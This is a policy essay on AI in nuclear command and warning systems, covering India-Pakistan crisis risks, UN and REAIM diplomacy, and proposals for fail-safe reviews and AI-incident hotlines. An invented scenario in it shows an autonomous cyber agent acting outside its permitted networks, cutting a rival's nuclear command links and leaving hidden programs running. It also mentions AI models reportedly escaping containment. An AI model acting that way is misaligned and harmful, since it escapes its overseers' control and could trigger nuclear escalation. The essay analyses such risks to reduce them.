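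AI cannot make ground radars detect missiles beyond the horizon. It could shorten the time that crews spend comparing radar tracks, but with only 38 seconds of warning, there is little time to save. It might help more by making better use of radars on aircraft. From 9,000 metres up, a radar could in principle detect the same low-flying missile about 400 kilometres away, which would give more than seven minutes' warning. Picking out a small missile against the ground is difficult, but software that recognises patterns may be good at it. However, radar aircraft are obvious targets in a war, so Pakistan might lose them when it needed them most.

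Even perfect tracking would not answer Sanaullah's question. Software can recognise a BrahMos by its speed and path, but radar cannot show whether the warhead is nuclear. India describes the missile as conventional, while many Pakistanis suspect that it could carry a nuclear weapon. A program trained on past launches would have only conventional examples, so it would label every BrahMos conventional. If its designers distrusted that answer, they could set it to assume a higher chance of a nuclear warhead, but it would then raise more false alarms. Either way, its output would reflect its designers' beliefs about India. Only India can improve those beliefs, for instance by explaining how it separates conventional missile units from nuclear ones.

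In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army rocket force for conventional missiles, so Indian crews, too, will have to distinguish its launches from those of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

The 45-second deadline is also less absolute than it sounds. Pakistan keeps many of its missiles on trucks, and one cruise missile could not destroy them all. If the warhead were nuclear, the explosion would make that clear. Neither country is known to have adopted launch on warning. Leaders would feel forced to decide before impact mainly if they thought the missile was about to kill them or cut their links to the forces, and a strike so close to the Strategic Plans Division makes that fear reasonable. The safest remedy is a command system that still works after losing a headquarters. India has planned for this since at least 2003, when its government reviewed alternative chains of command for retaliation,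 as Saalman notes. An AI system that assessed the missile in five seconds would do much less to reassure Pakistan's leaders, and might tempt them to decide in the remaining 33 seconds.

### What the two governments say about AI

India has published a great deal about military AI but almost nothing about its nuclear uses. A 2018 defence ministry task force listed nuclear warfare as a possible field for AI but gave no details. Saalman found that a long official catalogue of defence uses of AI from July 2022 does not contain the word "nuclear". The documents mostly concern border incursions, terrorism and conventional warfare. The Indian envoys refused to discuss the subject with her in 2018, so their refusal is weak evidence of current policy.

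Saalman also found signs that India uses AI in manufacturing its Agni and Prithvi missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. Using AI to build missiles is very different from using it in a launch decision. On conventional weapons, India told a United Nations meeting in May 2025 that human judgement and oversight were essential in the use of autonomous weapons, but it wanted any rules to exclude weapons already in service that have a human in or on the loop.

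In 2023 Prakash Menon, a retired Indian general, called on India to declare that it would not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri came close to this in Geneva in February 2026, when he said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. India's nuclear doctrine had reserved that decision for a political council under the prime minister since 2003.

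Pakistan has been more vocal than India. It supports human control over nuclear use and has called since 2013 for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that during the May conflict one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and high-speed dual-capable cruise missiles against another for the first time. He meant India, which would dispute that its BrahMos cruise missile is dual-capable. Asif also warned that AI shortens the time for decisions and leaves less room for diplomacy.

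Pakistan has an interest in this argument, because India has more money to spend on such weapons. But Pakistan also has less territory in which to absorb a surprise, and it keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, while India has promised in its doctrine not to. Pakistan could therefore misjudge a conventional missile and respond with nuclear weapons without departing from its declared policy. Neither government appears to have proposed bilateral talks on AI in nuclear warning.

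### Contacts in 2026

Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, wrote in The Straits Times' *India-Pakistan ties* (2026) that the relationship was perhaps colder than at almost any point since 1947. The two sides have still met unofficially. The Financial Express' *India, Pakistan 'held backchannel talks' after Op Sindoor* (2026) reports at least four such meetings between the conflict and April 2026, two of them with serving officials present. The latest was in Doha in February.

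The most relevant meeting took place in Colombo in June. Yousaf (2026), in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*, reported that the participants included a former Indian army chief, a senior figure from Modi's party and, according to his sources, foreign ministry officials from both countries. Sri Lankan media said the main aim was to improve communication during crises. The published accounts also mention terrorism and water, but not nuclear weapons or AI.

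Misri dismissed the meeting within days. In The Pioneer's *India has no role in India-Pak track 2 talks* (2026), he said there was "no official participation" and that the government took no official notice of such events. Hindustan Times' *Govt says Track-2 dialogues with Pakistan outside its purview* (2026) reports that a junior minister gave Parliament much the same answer in August. Misri and Yousaf's sources could both be telling the truth, since any officials in Colombo would have been there in a private capacity. But the denial leaves anything the participants worked out there without official standing in Delhi. A retired diplomat who had attended earlier rounds told Yousaf that Modi's government was not yet ready to make a move.

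Afzal (2026), in *India and Pakistan Need a New Strategic Dialogue*, reported that more than 100 prominent Indians and Pakistanis jointly appealed to the two prime ministers in July. Chaudhry (2026), a former Pakistani foreign secretary, saw an urgent need for ways to defuse tension during crises in *How do Pakistan and India go from conflict to dialogue?* Some Indian commentators think the existing channels are enough. Raksha Anirveda's *Track dialogue India should avoid talks with Pakistan* (2026) argues that India can send any firm message through the DGMO hotline or friendly governments, and that unofficial talks only give Pakistan an advantage. India can use those channels to say what it will do if attacked. But when it accidentally fired a missile in March 2022, it did not, as far as is publicly known, use the same hotline to explain.

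In November 2026, Pakistani minister Musadik Malik travelled to India for an event of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes both countries. An opposition legislator from Indian-administered Kashmir welcomed the visit and called for bilateral talks to resume, according to Webindia123's *Dialogue must resume; they should build relations* (2026). The Express Tribune's *India urged to choose talks over provocation* (2026) reported Malik as saying that Pakistan was open to discussions based on evidence and that dialogue did not mean compromising its positions.

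## Five-power, United Nations and unofficial talks as substitutes

India and Pakistan do not discuss nuclear weapons with each other, but in late 2025 both had to take a position at the United Nations on AI in nuclear command. Rivals also meet in several other forums. These forums have produced some useful statements, but there is no public sign that officers from two rival states have used them to compare how they check whether an alarm is real.

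### The five recognised powers

The P5 process is a series of meetings among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States that began in London in 2009. It has no secretariat, so the five countries take turns coordinating the meetings for about a year each. China took over in August 2024, and France was coordinating them by October 2026. The main products are the glossary of nuclear terms and a joint statement of January 2022, in which the five leaders repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and since then the five have met mainly at the level of experts and middle-ranking officials, as in Cairo in June 2023.

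On paper, the P5 process is the obvious forum for discussing AI. Washington wants China in any nuclear talks, Moscow wants Britain and France, and the process already includes all of them. China does not object to the format, since it wants the five states to negotiate a no-first-use treaty.

But the five have no common text on AI. Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023) found that they increasingly recognised what AI could mean for nuclear command. Almost three years later, the Arms Control Association reported "no active discussions among or between the major nuclear-armed states" on how to put human control into practice.

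Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official in the first Trump administration, thinks the five powers lack the shared interest such talks need. In *Nuclear Doctrines and Prospects for P5 Dialogue*, Ford (2025) argued that Russia, and to some extent China, wants to upset the international order and may use talks to delay Western rearmament. This is a serious objection to broad talks on doctrine, but a weaker one to talks about false alarms, because even a government that makes deliberate nuclear threats gains nothing from an accidental war.

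Ford suggested that the five powers might discuss prohibiting Russia's Perimeter system, which he described as a crude AI that will launch all of Russia's nuclear weapons once someone has activated it and certain criteria are met. He did not mention the duty officers in the bunker. Since even a former official with his experience left them out, a Russian delegate could usefully start by clarifying who fires the missiles.

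### The Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it at a conference roughly every five years, most recently in New York in April and May 2026. Nearly every country belongs, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A final document needs consensus, which the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to reach. Russia blocked the 2022 text over its references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russian troops had occupied.

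Most of the statements on AI connected with the 2026 conference are in the national reports that governments prepared for it. Besides the American and Russian promises, there was one from France, which recalled its 2022 commitment to human control in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. The Arms Control Association last reviewed its survey of such promises in July, after the conference. The survey cites the national reports but no text that the conference as a whole agreed on.

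The reports make it easier to compare what governments promise, but a government that files one does not have to answer questions about it.

### The General Assembly resolution

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on what became the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

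The UN General Assembly's non-binding *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems, with or without AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also invites them to tell relevant forums how they carry this out, as far as national security allows.

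None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK, US | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | Premature; states with nuclear weapons should discuss it first, together with the rest of strategic stability |
| Israel | Against | None in its speeches of 30 October and 3 November |
| North Korea | Against | None in its speech of 30 October |
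| China | Abstained | Reportedly similar to the other recognised powers' reasons |
| India | Abstained | The subject is complex, states do not share an understanding of the terms, and AI could improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Reportedly, the text leaves out risks beyond NC3 and ignores differences in how states run their systems |

The Chinese and Pakistani reasons come from *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The paper's summary of China's position is hard to interpret because Russia's reasons differed from those of the three Western powers, and China could have shared either set.

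The Western complaint is partly justified, since the Assembly mentions that AI could help to verify disarmament but not that it could improve early warning. However, Australia and Switzerland made similar complaints and voted in favour, while Japan abstained, so a lack of balance hardly explains a vote against. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even in a non-binding text. That seems right, because the word "demands" and the coverage of whole command systems, not just the final decision, would give other states a standard to hold them to.

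Russia gave its reasons at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said states did not yet agree on what AI or human control means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different readings. This is a fair criticism of most existing promises. But the resolution also calls for states to develop common understandings, which Russia says must come first. If Russia would rather develop these among nuclear-armed states, it could propose the subject in the P5 process.

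Egypt's delegate complained afterwards that Mexico had given up much of the draft's original ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, and that they had still refused to support it. Mexico had even assured the committee that the text would create no new process and cost nothing.

The vote did produce two useful statements, because delegations explain their votes in public. On 3 November, an Indian delegate explaining the country's abstention said that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). That was three months before Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri took up the subject in Geneva.

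France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on 31 October also on behalf of the United Kingdom and the United States, reaffirmed human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration was therefore still using the full wording about half a year before it left "all actions critical to" out of its NPT report.

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026. On the same day in December 2025, it also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States also voted against this resolution, but China, France, India, Pakistan and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained. It provides for informal exchanges in Geneva, where those five can discuss military AI in meetings that are not labelled as nuclear talks.

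### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to bring governments, companies and researchers together. The summits' texts are voluntary, and each government decides whether to endorse them.

The first text, endorsed at The Hague in February 2023 by countries including China, the United States, France and Britain, contained no commitment on nuclear weapons. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia. The next text, from Seoul in September 2024, repeated the three-power formula on human control of nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. China did not endorse it, although two months later Xi Jinping accepted the narrower sentence in Lima.

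The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, went worse. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. They agreed to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, later listed 45 countries, of which only France, Pakistan and Britain have nuclear weapons. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, noted that neither Washington nor Beijing had endorsed the text, and it doubted whether there would be another summit.

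No two of those three states are nuclear rivals, and neither were any two of the four that endorsed the nuclear sentence in Seoul. India, Russia, Israel and North Korea have endorsed none of the texts. Pakistan's signature is useful because it put a promise about nuclear use on record before India did, but it does not give Pakistani officers anyone to ask about Indian missiles. Su and colleagues recommended REAIM in October 2025 as a place for nuclear-armed and other states to align their principles, but four months later that advice looked much less promising.

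### Unofficial talks

Beijing suspended its official nuclear consultation with Washington in 2024, but Chinese experts still discuss nuclear accidents with Americans. On 9 and 10 November 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, led a delegation to Beijing for the third round of a dialogue on fail-safe reviews. In such a review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for anything that could lead to the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. NTI's partners were the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts.

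Christine Wormuth, who runs NTI and was previously secretary of the US Army, led the American group, which also included three NTI staff members and Rebecca Hersman of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. According to NTI, the two sides discussed how to encourage their governments to carry out reviews and worked on principles for those reviews. They also compared views on how AI might create new nuclear risks and how fail-safe practices could adapt.

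This is closer to the subject than anything the two governments are known to have discussed. Ten days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and neither government's account mentions fail-safe reviews. NTI did not publish the draft principles or name the Chinese participants, whom it describes as experts and former officials, so outsiders cannot judge whether the officers who run China's warning system listen to any of them. The participants all attended in a personal capacity, so neither government has to act on what they drafted.

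Unofficial talks can also copy the wider official formats, as when experts from the five recognised nuclear powers held a roundtable in June 2024. In February 2025, three years after the official US-Russian dialogue last met, Ford gave his remarks on the P5 to an unofficial dialogue with Russians on military risks in Europe. The organisers had asked speakers to address AI in nuclear decisions.

### How an idea gets from experts to governments

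The promise of human control is the best-documented case of a proposal about AI and nuclear weapons becoming policy. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", and that Washington discuss AI and crisis stability separately with Russia and with China. Chris McGuire took the proposal on human control to the White House, and a shorter version appeared in the Lima statement.

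However, Congress had created the commission, so the idea did not come from talks with a rival. American and Chinese experts had been discussing limits on military AI since 2019 in a series of talks run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, and the idea may also have reached Beijing that way. The former American officials who have described the negotiations do not credit those talks.

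In one Cold War case, unofficial cooperation led to official cooperation. For decades Soviet governments had treated most proposals for foreign monitoring on their territory as a cover for spying. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near each other's nuclear test sites. By July American scientists were recording ground movements near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. The Reagan administration had no part in this. In 1988 the two governments held an official experiment in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site, and a 1990 protocol made such measurements part of a treaty limiting underground tests. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how scientists like these influenced Soviet policy.

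The scientists benefited because Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president, advised Mikhail Gorbachev directly, and because Gorbachev already wanted to show that a test ban could work. Other changes in Soviet policy were also making inspections acceptable by then, so the scientists were only partly responsible, but they did prove that foreigners could put instruments near a secret site without disaster. Experts on AI could attempt something similar by testing an incident form on invented malfunctions and giving both governments the results. They would still need someone who could get the form to the right officials. India's government has said publicly that it takes no notice of unofficial talks with Pakistan, which makes that harder in Delhi than it was in Moscow.

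### Numbers, secrecy and speed

The wider forums are best suited to work that involves no secrets. Russia and India complained in the UN debate that states do not agree on what the basic terms mean. A glossary could resolve much of this. The five recognised powers have already written one on nuclear terms, but India and Pakistan had no part in it. Su and colleagues suggest a format that could include both countries, the working groups of Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. The United States launched this initiative in 2019 for states with and without nuclear weapons.

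States without nuclear weapons are useful in such work because they raise questions that the nuclear powers prefer to avoid. Mexico's draft resolution, for example, led India to explain its vote. But these states also tend to treat reducing nuclear risk as a step towards disarmament, and most nuclear-armed states resist any text that does so. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (ORF, 2026), from an Indian think tank, lists this divide among the resolution's main limitations, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

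More detailed exchanges get harder with each additional delegation. An Indian officer willing to tell Pakistan in a bilateral meeting how India keeps its conventional missile units apart from its nuclear ones would probably say nothing at the United Nations. China would hear it too, and India's nuclear forces are partly meant to deter China. An American officer at a P5 meeting would have the same difficulty explaining to Russians, with Chinese officers listening, how the United States checks a warning.

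These forums are also too slow for a crisis. Mexico needed about five months to get a two-page text through the General Assembly. The P5 coordinator has no duty officers, and REAIM has met three times in three years. During the May 2025 fighting, only people in India could have told Pakistan what an incoming missile was carrying, and the quickest way to reach them was the hotline between the two armies.

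## What talks on AI and nuclear weapons could cover

If an AI system failed during a crisis, Indian and Pakistani officers could speak within minutes over the army hotline, but their governments have never agreed on what the officers would need to tell each other. No other pair of nuclear rivals has published an agreement on this either.

Several groups have listed what rivals could agree on in advance. Su and colleagues at SIPRI produced the broadest list. One of the most recent is by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who both take part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. In September 2026 they published American and Chinese proposals side by side in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. They want red lines around nuclear systems, human control over the most serious cyberattacks and a hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's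 *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Neither government has publicly endorsed the plan.

The table lists the main proposals, roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Item | What the two sides exchange | What stays secret | Verification | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Definitions in each language | Nothing | Not needed | All four relationships |
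| Which steps stay human | A list of decision steps and who acts at each | Software, alarm thresholds, locations | Not possible from outside | US-China first |
| Fail-safe reviews | The questions a review asks | The weaknesses it finds | Not needed | US-China, US-Russia |
| Notice of AI malfunctions | Identity, cause, scope, action taken | Code and most sensor data | The receiver compares the notice with its own data | All four |
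| No AI-enabled cyber interference with NC3 | A promise | Which networks belong to NC3 | Very hard | US-China |
| Testing standards | Principles and procedures | Test data, scores, code | Domestic audits | US-China |
| Limits on uncrewed nuclear delivery | A ban or restrictions by area | Design details | Partly possible | US-Russia |
| Rules of behaviour | Distances, signals, advance notices | Missions | Each side sees most breaches itself | Russia-NATO, US-China, India-Pakistan |

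### A shared vocabulary

The American and Chinese experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks found early on that without common definitions they could not tell exactly what the other side thought (Brookings 2025). In August 2024 the two teams published parallel lists of terms, the American one as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Parallel lists show disagreements that a single negotiated definition might hide with vague wording.

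According to Su and colleagues, NC3 in Chinese usage refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American term also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. This difference matters because a Chinese officer who promised to leave American NC3 alone might honestly believe that the promise did not cover a warning satellite.

"Human control" has a similar problem. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, writes that the aim is to secure the national leadership's absolute control by stopping other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions. The three Western powers' formula also covers the people who inform the leader. Jiang's reading makes it slightly awkward to treat Stanislav Petrov as a hero, since he was a lieutenant colonel who decided for himself that an alarm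 was false.

Agreeing on terms for accidents may be more urgent than defining control. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* distinguishes technical failures from deliberate government actions, and disrupting a system from destroying it. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, replied that Washington and Beijing should agree on what these categories mean and compile a joint list of the ways AI can fail. Duty officers could then use the list to fill in a form, even in the middle of the night.

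### Which steps stay human

Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, want states to go beyond "human in the loop" by deciding how much human control they require and setting red lines for how much AI they allow and what type. Each state could start by filling in a form that lists the seven steps of a nuclear decision, from detecting an attack to executing an order. Under "assess", a state might write that software may rank radar tracks, but that two officers see the original data and either can reject the ranking. The state would leave out the program's name, the threshold for an alarm and the officers' location.

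A rival could ask why a box was left empty, even though it could not check the answers in the others. The United States and China are the natural pair to begin, because they already filled in one of the seven boxes with their statement in Lima.

Kimball would go further and keep AI software from choosing targets, both in nuclear war plans and when those plans are revised during a war. American planners would probably resist, since revising strike options quickly is one of the uses of AI that interests them.

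### Fail-safe reviews

A state can carry out a fail-safe review of its own systems without a rival's consent. The United States has ordered two. Senator Sam Nunn initiated the first, and Defence Secretary Dick Cheney directed it. Its committee reported in 1992, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. Congress required the second in a December 2021 law.

The second review covers "the safety, security, and reliability" of American nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of and assess an attack (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2022). The law calls for an independent advisory committee so that the people who run the systems do not review their own work. The findings do not appear to be public.

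Reviewers of this kind ask who could send a false launch order, what would stop it, and what would happen if that safeguard failed. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2017 that the Pentagon had found such a weakness in the mid-1990s. Hackers might have been able to take over a naval transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. The Navy then required crews to confirm any unexpected order through a second source before accepting it.

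Where AI is used, reviewers would also want to know which programs handle the warning data, who supplied the training examples, whether an update can reach the command centre without a new test, and what the officers would use if they switched the program off. Su and colleagues recommend that any new review cover both failures of AI models and threats to information security.

Rivals could exchange these questions without the answers. A precedent dates from the 1960s, when the United States told the public about permissive action links, locks it had begun fitting to its nuclear weapons so that nobody could arm them without the right code. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks at a public conference in December 1962, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about the idea. Washington had an interest in Soviet weapons being hard to steal or misuse.

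Rivals should probably share safety methods but not the hardware or software itself. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but did not give it American locks for them, and Pakistani officers suspected that any such device would contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. They would have the same suspicion about AI safety software from abroad.

Three networks of former officials and experts have worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative since March 2020 to promote the reviews, according to Berghofer (2025). In February 2026, the European Leadership Network (2026) published a statement urging the five recognised nuclear powers to endorse the reviews jointly around the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that spring. The conference ended without an agreed document. For now, this work is most active in the unofficial American and Chinese group that met in Beijing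 in November 2026. Jiang also wants both governments to strengthen their own reviews and share whatever they can discuss openly.

### Notice of AI malfunctions

In the September plan, Jiang proposed a US-Chinese military hotline through which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Su and colleagues suggest similar hotlines between other rivals, particularly between India and Pakistan. Russia and the United States could use their existing risk reduction centres.

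Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that a hotline needs regular meetings to support it. They want officials to agree on definitions, share routine information, write the notification procedures and review each incident. Their model is the 1998 US-Chinese agreement on safety at sea, and they think such talks last when the subject is narrow and the meetings are regular. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California non-profit, also argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

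The channel that Trump and Xi approved in September still has no published threshold for reporting an incident. The simplest approach would be to define an incident by its effect, so that nobody has to decide whether a program counts as AI or superintelligence. The duty officer would send a notice if software had disrupted the other side's military networks or produced a false alarm that changed the alert level of nuclear forces.

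### A worked incident

The following case is invented, but both halves have some basis in real events. The Center for American Progress points to recent instances in which AI companies' internal models escaped containment and hacked third parties. Nuclear networks also fail without being attacked. In October 2010, an American base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour, and investigators blamed a faulty circuit card.

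Suppose two nuclear rivals, Northland and Southland, are in a dispute. Northland's cyber command runs an AI agent, a program that works through a long task without asking for approval at each step. Its task is to find intruders in Northland's military networks and cut them off.

At 2 a.m. the agent follows a trail to a telecommunications hub in Southland and starts shutting down its routers. The agent has permission to act only inside Northland's networks, but it treats the hub as part of the intrusion. Nobody in Northland knows that the hub also carries orders to Southland's missile forces, because Southland keeps this secret.

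At 2.03, Southland's duty officers lose contact with 40 of their 120 mobile launchers. No sensor shows an incoming missile. A broken cable could have caused the loss of contact, but so could an enemy preparing to attack and trying to prevent retaliation.

By 2.06, engineers have found hostile commands in the hub and recognise methods they associate with Northland. A general wakes the leader and prepares to disperse the other 80 launchers.

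At 2.08 a supervisor in Northland notices that the agent is working on foreign addresses and stops it. But the supervisor does not know that the agent has left smaller programs running inside the hub. For the next eight minutes, officers argue about whether to send a notice, which would reveal that their software can get into Southland's networks.

Northland sends a notice at 2.16. Southland asks for proof at 2.19, and by then its launchers are leaving their garages, where Northland's satellites may detect them. Northland sends a fuller notice at 2.25.

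| Field | First notice, 2.16 | Second notice, 2.25 | What Southland can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Northland's cyber command, with an agreed code | The same, with the name of the officer in charge | The code, and a call back on another line |
| Cause | An automated program acted without orders; investigation under way | The program mistook the hub for the source of an intrusion | Very little |
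| Scope | One hub; other damage unknown | The addresses of the affected routers | The list, against the faults it has found |
| Action taken | Program stopped at 2.08 | Smaller programs are still running; a command that removes them | Whether the command works |

Southland's engineers try the command on one isolated router at 2.33. It works, and by 2.40 they are back in contact with all 40 launchers.

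In the first notice, Northland reported in good faith that it had stopped the program, but Southland could see hostile commands still running. The notice looked like a lie to Southland's officers and nearly made things worse. A standard form should therefore require the sender to state what it does not yet know.

There are other reasons to doubt such a message. An attacker would also call the blackout an accident, to gain time. A command sent by the enemy could be a second attack, which is why the engineers tried it on one router. Someone could also use AI to fake the voice of a Northland general. Kahl suggests that the United States and China promise not to simulate each other's official communications, and agree on ways to authenticate text and voice. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, wants crisis channels to include technical checks that help the receiver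 tell a real failure from a hostile act.

The second notice is much more persuasive because an attacker who sent a working remedy would help end the blackout it needs. Suppose that Southland's officers still put the chance of an attack at 20% after the first notice. Suppose also that an innocent state has a 50% chance of sending a working remedy within half an hour, and an attacker only a 1% chance. If a working remedy arrives in that time, the officers' estimate should fall to about 0.5%. These figures are also invented, but they show why the channel has to carry technical detail as well as assurances.

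The sender's duty officer must be able to send the first notice without waiting for a minister, and needs an engineer nearby who can read the program's records. The receiver needs an officer whom the missile commanders trust. Godek and Elmgren would also involve people from industry, which makes sense if a company built the agent.

China may find the first requirement the hardest. According to AsiaOne, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. The two governments could approve the wording of a first notice in advance, so that sending it would be routine rather than a political decision, though a Chinese duty officer might still hesitate.

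The same fault could also disable the hotline. The Institute for Security and Technology is developing CATALINK, a communications system intended to keep working in a crisis, and Jiang recommends a hotline of this kind for when power and communications networks have failed.

### A promise to leave nuclear command alone

Experts have proposed at least four versions of a pledge on cyberattacks against NC3. Kahl's would bar each side from using AI to interfere with the other's NC3. Sisson's would let only humans initiate an AI-enabled attack on NC3. Jiang suggested in May that both sides refrain from attacking AI systems inside NC3, including by poisoning their data, and in September proposed banning attacks on NC3 by AI acting on its own.

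Kahl's and Sisson's pledges differ more than they seem to. If a general ordered an attack on a missile force's network and AI carried it out, he would break Kahl's pledge but not Sisson's. The same attack carried out by his staff without AI would break neither, even though the launchers would be just as cut off. A ban on all cyber interference with NC3, with or without AI, would be easier to explain to the people who have to obey it.

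It would also require states to give up more. Intelligence services want to read a rival's nuclear communications, and the victim of an intrusion cannot easily tell spying from preparations for sabotage. Jiang adds that the United States has pursued a "left-of-launch" strategy for years, aiming to disable enemy missiles before they fire, partly by cyber and electronic means. Washington might give this up against China but would want to keep it for North Korea.

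The two sides would also have to agree on which systems the pledge protects. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many other networks feed into them. Jiang wants the two sides to work out how to avoid networks that serve both nuclear and other purposes. Listing the protected systems would settle the question, but it would also show the other side what to target. India and Pakistan can exchange the coordinates of reactors partly because reactors are hard to hide.

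Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says agreed red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations are more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase of talks, which is probably right. But either state could set such limits on its own, by using what its spies know about the rival's nuclear networks to list places its AI agents may never enter. The list would be incomplete, and in the invented case Northland would have missed the hub. It would still prevent some accidents without revealing anything to the rival.

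Moscow and Washington addressed a related problem in their 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities. It covers interference with command and control networks, defined to include interrupting the flow of information. Officers who detect interference and think the other side's forces are causing it may tell those forces, who must end it quickly if they find they are responsible. Under a rule like this, Southland could have sent the first message at 2.06. However, the 1989 agreement applies only to forces operating near each other in peacetime, and only to interference that could injure people or damage equipment, so it would probably not cover a program sent from another continent.

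### Testing, reporting and audits

Kahl suggests that Washington and Beijing share their principles for testing military AI and describe the testing process, without exchanging code. An American delegation could explain, for example, that a warning program has to pass its tests again after every update, that some tests simulate a crisis in which half the sensors have failed, and that testers outside the project can block the program's use. The delegation would not share the radar data or test scores, because they would show a rival what the program misses.

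Nuclear rivals could borrow some ideas from civilian practice. Su and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier systems, and to a promise large AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, which has become known as a kill switch. Switching off a program is riskier in early warning than in a chatbot because it could leave a state blind during an attack. Officers would need an older method running alongside the program, and Jiang includes parallel systems among the subjects for talks.

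Kimball wants military officials from the nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits to confirm that they follow best practice. Kimball's July 2026 version of the proposal would send the reports to a standing group of governmental experts from many countries. No nuclear power will let foreigners audit its warning software. Domestic auditors are more realistic, at least in the United States, where the Government Accountability Office already examines nuclear command programmes for Congress and publishes some of its findings. Russia and China appear to have no auditor with the same independence.

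Advice on testing could make a rival's warning system less prone to false alarms, which would also benefit the state giving the advice. But it could also improve the rival's targeting, which would not benefit that state. Talks on standards should therefore start with warning software and leave targeting out.

### Uncrewed vehicles with nuclear weapons

Jiang proposes banning uncrewed vehicles from carrying nuclear weapons in three stages. China and the United States would first promise not to deploy such vehicles in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would then consult other states on a worldwide ban, and finally discuss a treaty. The first stage would require almost no change from either country, since neither is known to have such a vehicle in those areas.

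Su and colleagues also favour an early ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, because experts believe none is in operation yet. They think the ban might have to cover every autonomous platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states could not evade it by labelling a nuclear system as conventional. A ban that broad would also restrict conventional drones, which militaries are much less willing to give up.

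Any ban would need a careful definition, because every missile is uncrewed. Russia says that its nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile flew for about 15 hours in a test in October 2025, longer than many bomber missions. A definition based on whether a weapon can choose or change its target after launch would depend on software that satellites cannot observe. A definition based on travel time to the target would be cruder, but observers could partly check it by watching tests.

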